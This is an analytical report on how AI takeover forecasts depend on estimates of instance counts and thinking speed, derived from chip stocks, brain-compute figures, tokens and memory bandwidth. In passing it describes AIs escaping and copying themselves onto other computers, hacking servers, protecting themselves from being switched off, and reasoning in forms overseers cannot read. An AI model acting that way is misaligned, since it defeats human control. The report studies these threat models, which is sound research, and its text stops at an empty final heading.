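# How sensitive AI takeover scenarios are to assumptions about thinking speed and instance count

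## From computer chips to a number of minds: the terms needed

An AI takeover scenario is a story or forecast in which AI systems, acting together or alone, gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. Many of these scenarios are based on a calculation that converts a stock of computer chips into a number of AI minds running at some multiple of human speed. The scenario then describes what that many minds could do at that speed.

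Different methods of converting computing power into a number of workers give very different answers. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many full-time people OpenAI's chips could match on the tasks that its models can already do. Dividing the computing power of the chips by that of a human brain gives about 100,000 workers. Comparing the amount of text the models process with what a person gets through in a working day gives 2.4 million to 80 million. This gap matters for takeover scenarios that need a number of workers within the range of these estimates. It doesn't affect a scenario that needs ten thousand hackers, because every estimate is higher than that, or one that needs a workforce as large as humanity's, because every estimate is too low.

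Writers also define takeover differently. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) describes a literal defeat, after which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes AIs imposing their will on everyone else, by military means or through influence. The definition above is wider than either because it also covers a slow loss of control without any attack, provided that the result lasts and people do not want it. It excludes a brief disruption, as well as a world in which people knowingly hand decisions to AI systems and remain content with that.

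### The chain from chips to power

The calculation converts chips into the computation or memory available for running AI, then into a number of minds and a speed, then into useful output, and finally into power over events. Each step needs an estimated conversion factor, and an error in one factor affects every later result.

Forecasters usually count chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the leading AI company would be using about 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

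Only part of such a stock is used to run minds. A developer first trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers (the weights) until it performs well. Running the trained model is called inference. Dean allocates 6 percent of the leading company's computing power in late 2027 to running AI researchers and 35 percent to their experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses about 44 percent of its computing power, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, for inference of all kinds.

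Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory, is sometimes a better measure than processing power. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights and a record of the text so far from memory, so bandwidth often limits the model's speed. Dean therefore switches from processing power to bandwidth at this step. The specialised chip that he expects in 2027 equals 100 H100s in processing power but 200 in bandwidth, so the choice of measure alone changes the count by a factor of two.

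The ratio of inference capacity to chips also changes over time. An analysis by Jason Li (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*, November 18, 2026) found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who assumed that both grow at the same rate would have underestimated agentic inference capacity by a factor of almost 1.8 after that year.

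The next step gives the number of minds. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own working memory and its own task. In its simplest form the calculation is a division:

N = C / c

Here N is the number of instances, C is the capacity available for inference, and c is the capacity one instance needs to think at human speed.

In a worked example in his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. If its owner then used the same amount of computation to run it, that would provide 10¹⁶ seconds of thinking, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million instances for a year each. The result depends as much on the computation needed to run the AI as on the hardware. Karnofsky's figure for running it is one tenth of the central estimate in his source, a report by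 the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Changing only that figure to Cotra's central estimate lowers the result to 30 million, although Karnofsky notes that adopting all of the report's central assumptions would raise it instead.

The speed multiple, s, is how many times faster than a person an instance produces its stream of thought. On a fixed stock of chips, running instances faster means running fewer of them. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a company with 10 million H100s that devotes a fifth of them to running AI researchers. One researcher at human speed takes up a fifth of an H100, so the formula gives 10 million researchers. The company could instead run 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed, each taking up about ten H100s. The product N × s is 10 million either way, if we ignore that slower instances use chips more efficiently.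 Multiplying the 10 million human-speed researchers by 50 would therefore count every chip 50 times.

The simplest assumption about useful output is that it equals N × s. This treats ten instances as equivalent to one instance running ten times as fast, which is plainly wrong for some tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would find it only a bit sooner than one. Even the fast searcher has to wait for pages to load, and Amodei accepts that the response time of software and of the physical world may limit his fast AIs. How far real output falls below N × s as returns diminish is an empirical question.

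No formula covers the final step, from output to power over events. Karnofsky describes AIs that earn money, rent servers, recruit human allies and develop weapons. Amodei's examples include cyber operations, research on physical technologies, and statecraft. Sceptics reply that AIs have no bodies and that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky grants that the off switch would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find a way to protect itself. The assumptions here are largely about what people notice, how quickly they act, and how much machinery they have already connected to AI.

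### Speed, number and quality

The usual terms for the ways a mind can outdo people come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster. In Bostrom's example, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation or society. Bostrom imagines a planet with today's means of communication and a million times today's population, where about 700,000 people of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

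Speed helps most with long tasks whose steps must be done in order, while numbers help most with tasks that can be split into parts and checked separately. Some problems may not be solvable with either. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have produced *In Search of Lost Time*. Scenarios therefore differ in whether they rely more on speed or on numbers, even where the totals look alike.

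| Source | Instances (N) | Speed multiple (s) | Quality of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | several hundred million | about 1 (implied) | human level |
| Amodei | millions | 10 to 100 | above Nobel Prize winners |
| Dean, end of 2027 | about 1 million | 50 | far above any human |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 200,000 | 50 | best human researchers |

Karnofsky deliberately keeps quality at the human level to show that numbers alone would be dangerous enough. Amodei combines all three forms in what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but his speed figures vary. His definition gives a speed of 10 to 100 times human. Later he puts the population at 50 million, describes AI systems as hundreds of times faster than people, and has the country take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He concludes that such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the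 world if it chose to. That conclusion sounds equally plausible at any of those speeds, so it is unclear how much it depends on speed, if at all.

### Finding the breaking point

One way to answer is to treat a scenario as an argument and vary its numbers. An analyst can multiply or divide the instance count, N, by 10, then by 100, then by 1,000, and do the same with the speed, s. The analyst keeps the quality of each instance's thinking at the level the scenario assumes and looks for the premise that fails first. The breaking point is the smallest change in N or s that makes a premise implausible.

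A scenario can have several breaking points, as with Karnofsky's 300 million AI instances. He compares them with 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. A tenth of them would still outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by ten to one. A hundredth would roughly match those forces, and a thousandth would be about as large as the workforce of Intel or Google. The premise that AIs rival humanity in number fails early as the count falls. But Karnofsky also argues that a single AI could hack into enough servers to start multiplying, and that premise hardly depends on the initial number. A conclusion may therefore survive the loss of one premise if another route leads to it.

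Greenblatt and Lifland use a similar method on a narrower question, the pace of AI research. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. An ordinary one has 4,000 staff and a year to work. A slow one has 800 staff, none of them above today's median ability, and a week. An automated one has 200,000 staff, all of them world-class, and fifty years' worth of working time. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the slow company would make at most a tenth of the ordinary company's progress. He argues that the automated company should then make at least ten times the ordinary company's progress, and his best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who expects the slow company to fall far behind, but the automated one to gain little, has to explain why today's researchers happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping. That is a good reason to test both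 higher and lower numbers. But the companies differ in number, speed and quality all at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor matters. Varying N and s separately can show the effects of number and speed.

This report holds quality fixed partly because nobody has a unit for it. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor. Also, if quality could vary, a defender could always repair a premise that fails with a tenth of the instances by making each instance cleverer, and then no result could count against the scenario.

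The test leaves out how capable each instance is, which can matter far more than speed or the number of instances. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that current AIs cannot do however much inference they use, and running a thousand times as many instances would not help with such a task. In an earlier piece for Edge, Bostrom suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than advantages in processing power and memory.

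In Dean's forecast, the number of AI researchers doubles from 300,000 to 600,000 between the first and last quarters of 2027, and their speed rises from 230 to 430 tokens per second, so N × s grows less than fourfold. Computing power for experiments grows about fivefold. Over the same months, the progress multiplier (how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with people alone) climbs from 4 to 2,000, a 500-fold increase. Even if the gains in N × s and computing power multiplied in full, a factor of roughly 25 would remain, and in the forecast most of it has to come from better thinking.

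Quality can also change during a scenario. Bostrom argued that any one form of superintelligence could in time develop the others, and if extra instances work on AI research, a larger number of AIs leads to higher quality. The test therefore needs to specify a moment, such as the day the AIs begin their bid for control or the month they take over the research.

A breaking point is also hard to interpret unless it is compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI's figures for a single company's chips range from 100,000 workers to 80 million, almost three orders of magnitude. A scenario that fails when N falls tenfold therefore depends on a conversion from chips to minds that nobody can yet make with confidence. If a scenario still holds after a thousandfold cut, critics would do better to question its other assumptions.

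## How many instances a given stock of chips can run

Forecasters estimate how many instances a stock of chips can run in four main ways. They divide the chips' computing power by that of a human brain, ask how many instances the hardware that trained a model could run, count the tokens the chips produce, or work out how many instances the chips' memory can serve at once. All four methods amount to the division N = C / c, and they differ mostly in their values for c, the capacity one instance needs.

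By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, OpenAI's inference chips, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. The estimate assumes that the chips use fast, low-precision arithmetic and reach only 5 to 30 percent of their peak rate. A forecaster who used the peak rate would start with 3 to 20 times as much computing power.

### Dividing by the power of a brain

The brain comparison takes c from neuroscience. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives a range of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. One way to get this range is to multiply the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, by the 1 to 100 operations a computer might need to reproduce each signal's effect. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second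 would be enough, given the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day come to about 1.16 × 10²⁰ per second. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each brain, that equals the computation of about 116,000 brains. At 10¹³ it equals about 12 million, and at 10¹⁷ about 1,200. Carlsmith's range therefore leaves the number of minds uncertain by a factor of 10,000, even if everyone agrees on how much computation the chips provide.

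Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues for a figure near the low end. He prefers 10¹⁴ over 10¹⁵, which raises the count for OpenAI's chips to 1.2 million. He thinks slow processes inside neurons, such as cascades of protein signals, mainly affect how hard a brain-like AI would be to create, and have much less effect on how much computation it would need to run. He also warns against mistaking unfamiliar chemistry for complex computation, since a protein cascade might do a job as simple as adding one to a counter. Similarly, the compiled code of a chess program looks inscrutable to someone who has never heard of chess, but a programmer who knows the game could get a basic version working in a few days.

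Byrnes's figure is for a future kind of AI that works more like a brain than a language model does, so it is only a limited guide to how many instances could run in scenarios built on language models. Carlsmith's figures are limited in a similar way because they estimate the hardware that would be enough for some program, perhaps one that nobody has written. Existing models may need far more or far less.

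### Reusing the hardware that trained the model

A developer that has just finished training a model has at least the chips that trained it, and can switch them to running it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many instances this would allow for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He assumed that training had taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which implies hardware that performs about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token. Davidson estimated that GPT-4 had 500 billion parameters, so each token would take 10¹² operations and the training hardware could produce 3 million tokens per second. He put a person's thinking, speaking and writing at about 10 tokens per second combined, so the hardware could run 300,000 instances at that rate.

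The size of the model drops out of this calculation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, three times as many as inference takes for each token of output, so the parameters cancel:

N = 3D / (t × r)

Here D is the number of tokens in the training data, t is the length of the training run in seconds, and r is the number of tokens per second that an instance needs to keep up with a person. Davidson's assumptions imply about ten trillion tokens of data, which again gives 300,000 instances. A larger model takes more compute to run, but its developer also needs proportionately more hardware to train it in the same time.

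Forecasts for later models depend on how much computation each token takes. Davidson assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before. Training then takes a hundred times the computation, while the number of instances rises only tenfold, to 3 million for the next generation and 30 million for the one after. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that efficiency gains would keep the computation per token roughly constant. The number of instances would then rise a hundredfold with each generation, and after two generations the forecasts would differ by a factor of 100. Aschenbrenner also put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens per minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. Using that rate alone would raise Davidson's 300,000 instances to 1.8 million.

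The more computation a human-level AI takes to train, the more instances its developer can run on the day it is finished. In a 2023 report, Davidson considered an AI that needs 10³⁶ operations to train and 10¹⁶ operations per second to run. The computation used to train it would be enough to run about 3 trillion instances for a year. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million comes from the same calculation with smaller numbers. People who think human-level AI would take enormous amounts of computation, and so doubt that it is close, should therefore expect more instances if it does arrive.

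Byrnes objects that the training hardware is often the wrong hardware to count. The AIs might escape and copy themselves onto other computers, or a thief might put the model on the internet. Other companies might build an equivalent model, or the original developer might earn so much from each chip that it could outbid everyone else for more. In each case, Byrnes would count how many instances most of the world's computers, including home PCs, could run.

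Defenders of the training-run figure reply that long contracts already tie up many of the world's chips, that rival AI companies would compete for the rest, and that a government might forbid running such a model on outside servers. Byrnes accepts that there could be a period when only the developer's own chips run the AI, but he doubts that anything done then would change what follows. The dispute is partly about timing. The training-run figure suits a scenario in which AIs attempt a takeover from inside the company that built them, soon after training. If they first spread or earn money, the estimate should assume a much larger stock of chips.

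Another objection is that it may take many instances to match one human researcher. The first AI able to transform the world might need huge amounts of inference, for example a large swarm of instances working on every problem, and the whole swarm might equal a single brilliant researcher. If an AI needs 1,000 tokens for every token of human thought, the number of human-equivalent workers is a thousand times lower than the formula gives. Some defenders of high counts expect such an AI to remove most of this waste within hours or days. Nobody has evidence for an improvement that fast, but researchers can measure how many tokens today's models use on a task.

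### Counting tokens

Epoch AI used such measurements in its 2025 comparison of OpenAI's models with human workers. It estimated the models' daily output in two ways. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, so each token took 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing 10²⁵ operations by that gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for outside developers' use of the models, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into one with a median of 19 trillion.

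Human thinking is harder to measure because people think far more than they say or write. Epoch AI assumed a thinking speed of 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI's models do the work of 80 million people.

This treats a token from GPT-5 as worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI checked that assumption using tests by METR, which measures how long a task (in human working time) an AI can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words per minute would use about 30,000 tokens in that hour, so GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 tokens for each human one. A full day's work would take it 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the count to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The ratio varies with the task. For instance, GPT-5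 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would use.

The table compares these results with the brain-based estimates for the same chips. The usual brain figures assume a person who thinks 24 hours a day, while the token figures assume an eight-hour day, so the last column uses eight hours for both.

| What one worker needs | Workers, as usually calculated | Workers, with an eight-hour day throughout |
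|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10¹³ operations per second | 12 million | 35 million |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 116,000 | 350,000 |
| Brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second | 1,200 | 3,500 |
| 240,000 tokens a day (human thinking speed) | 80 million | 80 million |
| 800,000 tokens a day (fewest in the METR tasks) | 24 million | 24 million |
| 8 million tokens a day (most in the METR tasks) | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |

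Epoch AI combined its two token rates into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It called the brain-based estimate of about 100,000 workers "around 500× smaller" than its own, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. If both estimates assume an eight-hour day, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 20. Using Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ in the brain-based estimate would reduce the gap to a factor of 2 and put that estimate well inside Epoch AI's interval.

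The rest of the gap comes from the computation needed to run each instance. A thinking speed of 380 words per minute is about 8 tokens per second, which requires roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations per second with GPT-5. That is 200 to 1,200 times less than Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and below the bottom of his range. Using the token counts from the METR tasks instead raises the requirement to between 3 trillion and 170 trillion. A language model can therefore produce words at human speed with much less computation than a brain may need, but it loses part of that saving by producing more words. Because the token method covers only tasks that current models can complete, using it for scenarios about future AI means assuming that more capable models will need about as much computation to run.

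### Counting memory

Counting operations can also give the wrong answer for instances that work on long tasks, because memory bandwidth often limits them. Instances on the same chips can share each read of the weights, but each instance has its own record of the text (context) it is working on, which grows with the text.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and each instance's record takes up a little under 0.3 gigabytes at about 8,500 tokens of context. The rack can serve about 1,800 such instances before it spends more time reading their records than the weights. At 128,000 tokens of context, each record is about 15 times as large, so the rack reaches that point at about 120 instances. Long inputs also take more processing, because the model must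 relate each token to all the earlier ones.

After calibrating this model against 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated at the end of 2025. These were Nvidia's newest chips and made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate was 20 billion with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000, assuming that each user needs at least 35 tokens per second. If each instance got exactly that rate, the chips could run about 570 million instances with the shortest inputs but only 14 million with the longest. Input length alone therefore changes the count by a factor of 40.

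The low end is closer to what a takeover scenario requires, since an AI that plans, writes software and coordinates with others for days must keep track of a lot. It is also closer to current use. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra 2026) reports that long tasks with many steps now dominate the traffic that AI companies handle. But the factor of 40 may be too large. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that the chips process the whole input for each request, whereas most of an agent's input on a long task is text that it has already processed. In the workload that Quilici and colleagues released, the chips can reuse more than 95 percent of the stored record from one step to the next.

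*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) gives a larger estimate, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. This memory limits AI chip production, so Li and Bye use its projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could produce. They then multiply that number by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent in their estimate is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, so it is an instance in this report's sense.

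Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page that summarises its research, puts the number of agents that can run at once on leading models at 33 to 171 million. The inputs it lists are the memory supply, benchmarks of how well chips serve models, and the cost of an hour of an agent's work. Li and Bye get about 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model from China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents this figure as an upper bound that assumes cheap models. The choice of model therefore changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58.

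A benchmark of the same model gives a rough number of agents per chip. According to NVIDIA, it replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting minimum speed standards. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. If Li and Bye used a similar figure, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, and each of those chips would run only one to five agents on a leading model.

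The same result shows a weakness in counting hardware in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines the unit by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform. By that measure, an H200 equals one H100 and a GB300 equals two or three, yet the GB300 ran about 40 times as many agents as the H200. Two companies with equal stocks of H100-equivalents could therefore run very different numbers of instances if one has newer chips.

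### Whose chips, and for how many hours

Estimates also differ in whose chips they count. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still under half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, open models, and other systems, such as those that recommend videos and posts.

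These shares refer to the chips a lab uses, whether or not it owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but its lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that, because Google rents out many of its chips and needs others for its own products. In a takeover scenario, the relevant stock is the chips the AIs can get access to. An AI confined to its developer's systems can use at most that developer's share, while a stolen model could run on any suitable chips the thief controls.

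A single lab's share of the world's AI computing power may also grow. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading labs that together start with 20 percent and expand a third faster than the rest of the industry. They would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five.

Only some of a lab's chips run finished models. OpenAI's inference share is 44 percent, so halting all training and experiments would multiply its instances by about 2.3. The million AI researchers in Dean's forecast use only 6 percent of their company's computing power. Li and Bye in effect assign every chip to agents, but their revenue estimate assumes that only 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers. Applying that share to their count would leave 7 to 34 million agents on leading models. Their count is also of the agents that the chips could support, and they warn that this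 supply may exceed demand.

Working hours add another multiplier. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so one agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert 33 to 171 million agents into roughly 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and 1.9 billion into 8 billion. The ratio ignores any difference in speed or quality. Epoch AI's 7 million workers from 2025 should be multiplied by only 1.4, to add weekends, rather than by 4.2, because that estimate already divides the tokens from a full 24 hours by the tokens in an eight-hour working day.

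The difference between the 7 million workers of 2025 and the 140 to 700 million of 2026 comes mainly from the hardware counted. Counting all the world's AI chips instead of only OpenAI's inference chips multiplies the 7 million by 15 to 23. The 2026 estimate also looks about two years further ahead. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and two more years at that rate add a factor of 11. Together, these adjustments would raise the 7 million to 1.2 to 1.7 billion workers, which is 1.6 to 12 times Li and Bye's figures for leading models. The token and memory methods therefore differ by about an order of magnitude at most when they cover the same hardware, while the choice of whose chips to count, and in which year, changes the total by a factor of 160 to 250.

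## What it means for an AI to think many times faster than a person

Writers on takeover often assume that an AI thinks 5 to 100 times faster than a person, but they do not all measure the same thing. Speed could mean how fast chips switch compared with neurons, how fast an AI and a person produce words, or how long each takes to finish a task. For a language model that produces 100 tokens per second, the ratio is several hundred million for switching speed, roughly 7 to 60 for producing words, and about one for finishing tasks.

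### Switching speed

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, typically fire a few times per second, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. An AI chip runs at one to two billion clock cycles per second. The ratio between these rates doesn't by itself show how much faster a digital mind could think.

A clock cycle is a far smaller step than a thought. When a language model produces 100 tokens per second, the chip's clock ticks 10 to 20 million times for every token. GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. A chip can do many of these at the same time, but others have to wait for an earlier result, because the model passes each token through a stack of layers and each layer works on the output of the one before. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four multiplications of large tables of numbers in each layer that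 have to happen one after another. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, so it goes through 320 of these steps per token. It normally has to finish them before it can start on the next token, which depends on the previous one.

The firing rate of a neuron is an equally poor guide to the speed of a brain, because billions of neurons work at once.

### What limits one stream of tokens

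An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its entire 80 gigabytes of memory. It has to read the model's weights for every token, so a model that fills this memory can produce at most about 41 tokens per second for one user. Sharing each read among many users does not make any one user's stream faster.

Splitting the model across several chips speeds up the stream because each chip reads only its share of the weights. But the chips have to combine their results after every multiplication. On H100s, Erdil puts the fixed delay at about 7 microseconds for each exchange, plus 4 to launch each calculation. Over 320 steps this adds up to 3.5 milliseconds, which would limit the speed to 290 tokens per second even if reading the weights took no time. The exchanges also take longer with more chips, so beyond a certain number, extra chips slow the stream. In Erdil's full model, Llama 3 70B, which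 is the same size, runs fastest on 24 H100s, at about 150 tokens per second. A company that buys ten times as many chips can therefore run ten times as many instances, but its fastest instance will be no faster.

Better chips increase the speed at which models produce tokens, but only slowly. When texts are short, doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by about 20 percent or less. Chips from Groq, a company that specialises in inference, have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but in 2024 they produced tokens only two to three times as fast as the fastest service using Nvidia chips. Erdil calculates that the top speed for Llama 3 70B rises only from 105 to 152 tokens per second over three generations of Nvidia chips, from the V100 to the H100.

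Developers can also make a model faster by changing the software. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, which can roughly double the speed. A smaller model is faster too, but as a rule of thumb speed rises only with the square root of the reduction in size, so a tenfold gain would take a model a hundred times smaller.

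Bandwidth matters more when texts are long. With a 100,000-token context, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, has to read an extra 36 gigabytes of stored context for each token it generates.

These delays are a problem for the highest speeds in Dean's forecast. For early 2027 he assumes a model with 10 trillion weights and 250 layers. He calculates that it could reach 1,350 tokens per second if it were spread over ten purpose-built chips with no communication delay between them. With the H100's delays, the thousand steps for each token would take about 11 milliseconds, which allows only 93 tokens per second. Speculative decoding could double that. Running parts of each layer side by side, which leaves two steps in sequence instead of four, could double it again to about 370. Dean's average of 230 tokens per second for early 2027 is therefore plausible, but reaching 1,350 would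 require both changes and delays about a quarter as long. That may be achievable, since each chip he imagines is 60 times the size of an H100 and could keep much more of the communication within the chip.

Cerebras, another chipmaker, already builds chips on this scale by turning an entire silicon wafer into one chip. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), its latest chip, the WSE-3, has 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of the H100 but only 44 gigabytes of memory, about half as much. At that bandwidth it could read its whole memory almost 480,000 times a second, so other delays would limit its speed. But its memory is too small for a large model. Kimi K2.6, whose weights take up 500 gigabytes, would need twelve wafers before storing any text. At Dean's estimate of $2 million to $3 million per wafer, they would cost $24 million to $36 million.

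According to Stratechery, speed probably won't remain a priority for agents. People dislike waiting for an answer, but they mind less if an agent working overnight takes a little longer. Slower, cheaper memory that holds more context might then be the better purchase. In the 2024 chatbot market, by contrast, speed seemed to matter a great deal. To reproduce the prices and speeds on offer, Erdil had to assume that customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of the speed at which it was generated. If Stratechery is right, the chips that companies install for agents may be poorly suited to running a few instances very fast. But this reasoning depends on the agent having no opponent. An AI trying to act before human defenders respond would have a strong reason to want speed.

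In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues tested current chips on long tasks, using their benchmark of recorded coding sessions. They compared the chips at 90 tokens per second per user for the open model Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights, and at 150 for GLM 5.3, which has 744 billion. The chips served many users at these speeds, so a single stream could run faster.

Agents also spend time waiting for each response to begin. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 tokens of output. At 150 tokens per second, writing 413 tokens takes 2.8 seconds. The researchers expect a typical production system for agents to start nine in ten responses within 0.2 to 5 seconds, depending on the system. A 0.2-second wait lowers the average speed to 140 tokens per second, and a 5-second wait lowers it to 53.

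### How fast people think

To turn tokens per second into a speed multiple, a forecaster has to divide by the speed of human thought, which is much harder to measure. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second, or 600 per minute. That is faster than most people read. Epoch AI uses 380 words per minute. Aschenbrenner uses 100 tokens per minute, or about 75 words, which is slower than ordinary speech. He calls this a rough order-of-magnitude estimate in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

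Another baseline comes from neuroscience. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, although the senses take in about a billion. The 10-bit figure is an average across activities such as speaking, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube, and it counts only choices that change the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts as information but variations that leave the text unchanged do not.

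English text carries 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*. At five letters per word, 10 bits per second is 80 to 120 words per minute, close to Aschenbrenner's figure. The table shows what each baseline implies for an AI producing 100 tokens per second and for one producing 430, Dean's average for the end of 2027.

| Baseline | Human tokens per second | Speed multiple at 100 tokens per second | Speed multiple at 430 tokens per second |
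|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: 10 words per second | 13.3 | 7.5 | 32 |
| Epoch AI: 380 words per minute | 8.4 | 12 | 51 |
| Zheng and Meister: 10 bits per second | 1.8 to 2.7 | 37 to 56 | 160 to 240 |
| Aschenbrenner: 100 tokens per minute | 1.7 | 60 | 260 |

The choice of baseline alone changes the speed multiple by a factor of eight. For example, Aschenbrenner supposes that automated researchers might start at about 5 times human speed, which is 8 tokens per second on his baseline. The same researchers would think at about human speed on Epoch AI's baseline and more slowly than people on Dean's.

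Dean's 430 tokens per second comes to 32 times human speed on his own baseline, although his summary gives 50. The scenario, *AI 2027*, also uses higher multiples than his quarterly figures imply. Its fictional company's AI researchers run at 30 times human speed in March 2027 and 50 times in September, while Dean's figures for those quarters come to 17 and 27 times. Most of this difference disappears once the number of instances is included, because the story has fewer but faster ones. In September, its 300,000 instances at 50 times human speed give an N × s of 15 million, while Dean's 500,000 at 27 times give 13.5 million. Dean's own figures differ more for the end of 2027, when the million instances at 50 times human speed in his summary give 50 million and his quarterly figures give 19 million.

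None of these baselines is clearly right. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an objection to the figure of 10 bits per second by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person processes. The objection matters little for takeover scenarios, since planning and research are deliberate. A bigger problem is that the figure leaves out the intermediate thoughts behind each choice, whereas an AI's token count includes all its written reasoning, so comparing the two makes the AI look faster than it is. The baselines of Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner try to count inner thought, but only the part that resembles speech.

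Tokens may also stop being a good measure of an AI's thinking. *AI 2027* points out that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can pass at most 16.6 bits to its next step through each token. In March 2027 of the story, the company's AI starts feeding lists of several thousand numbers back into itself instead of words, which might carry over 1,000 times as much information per step. Dean's speeds would still measure steps per second, but nobody could convert them into words per second.

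### How long a task takes

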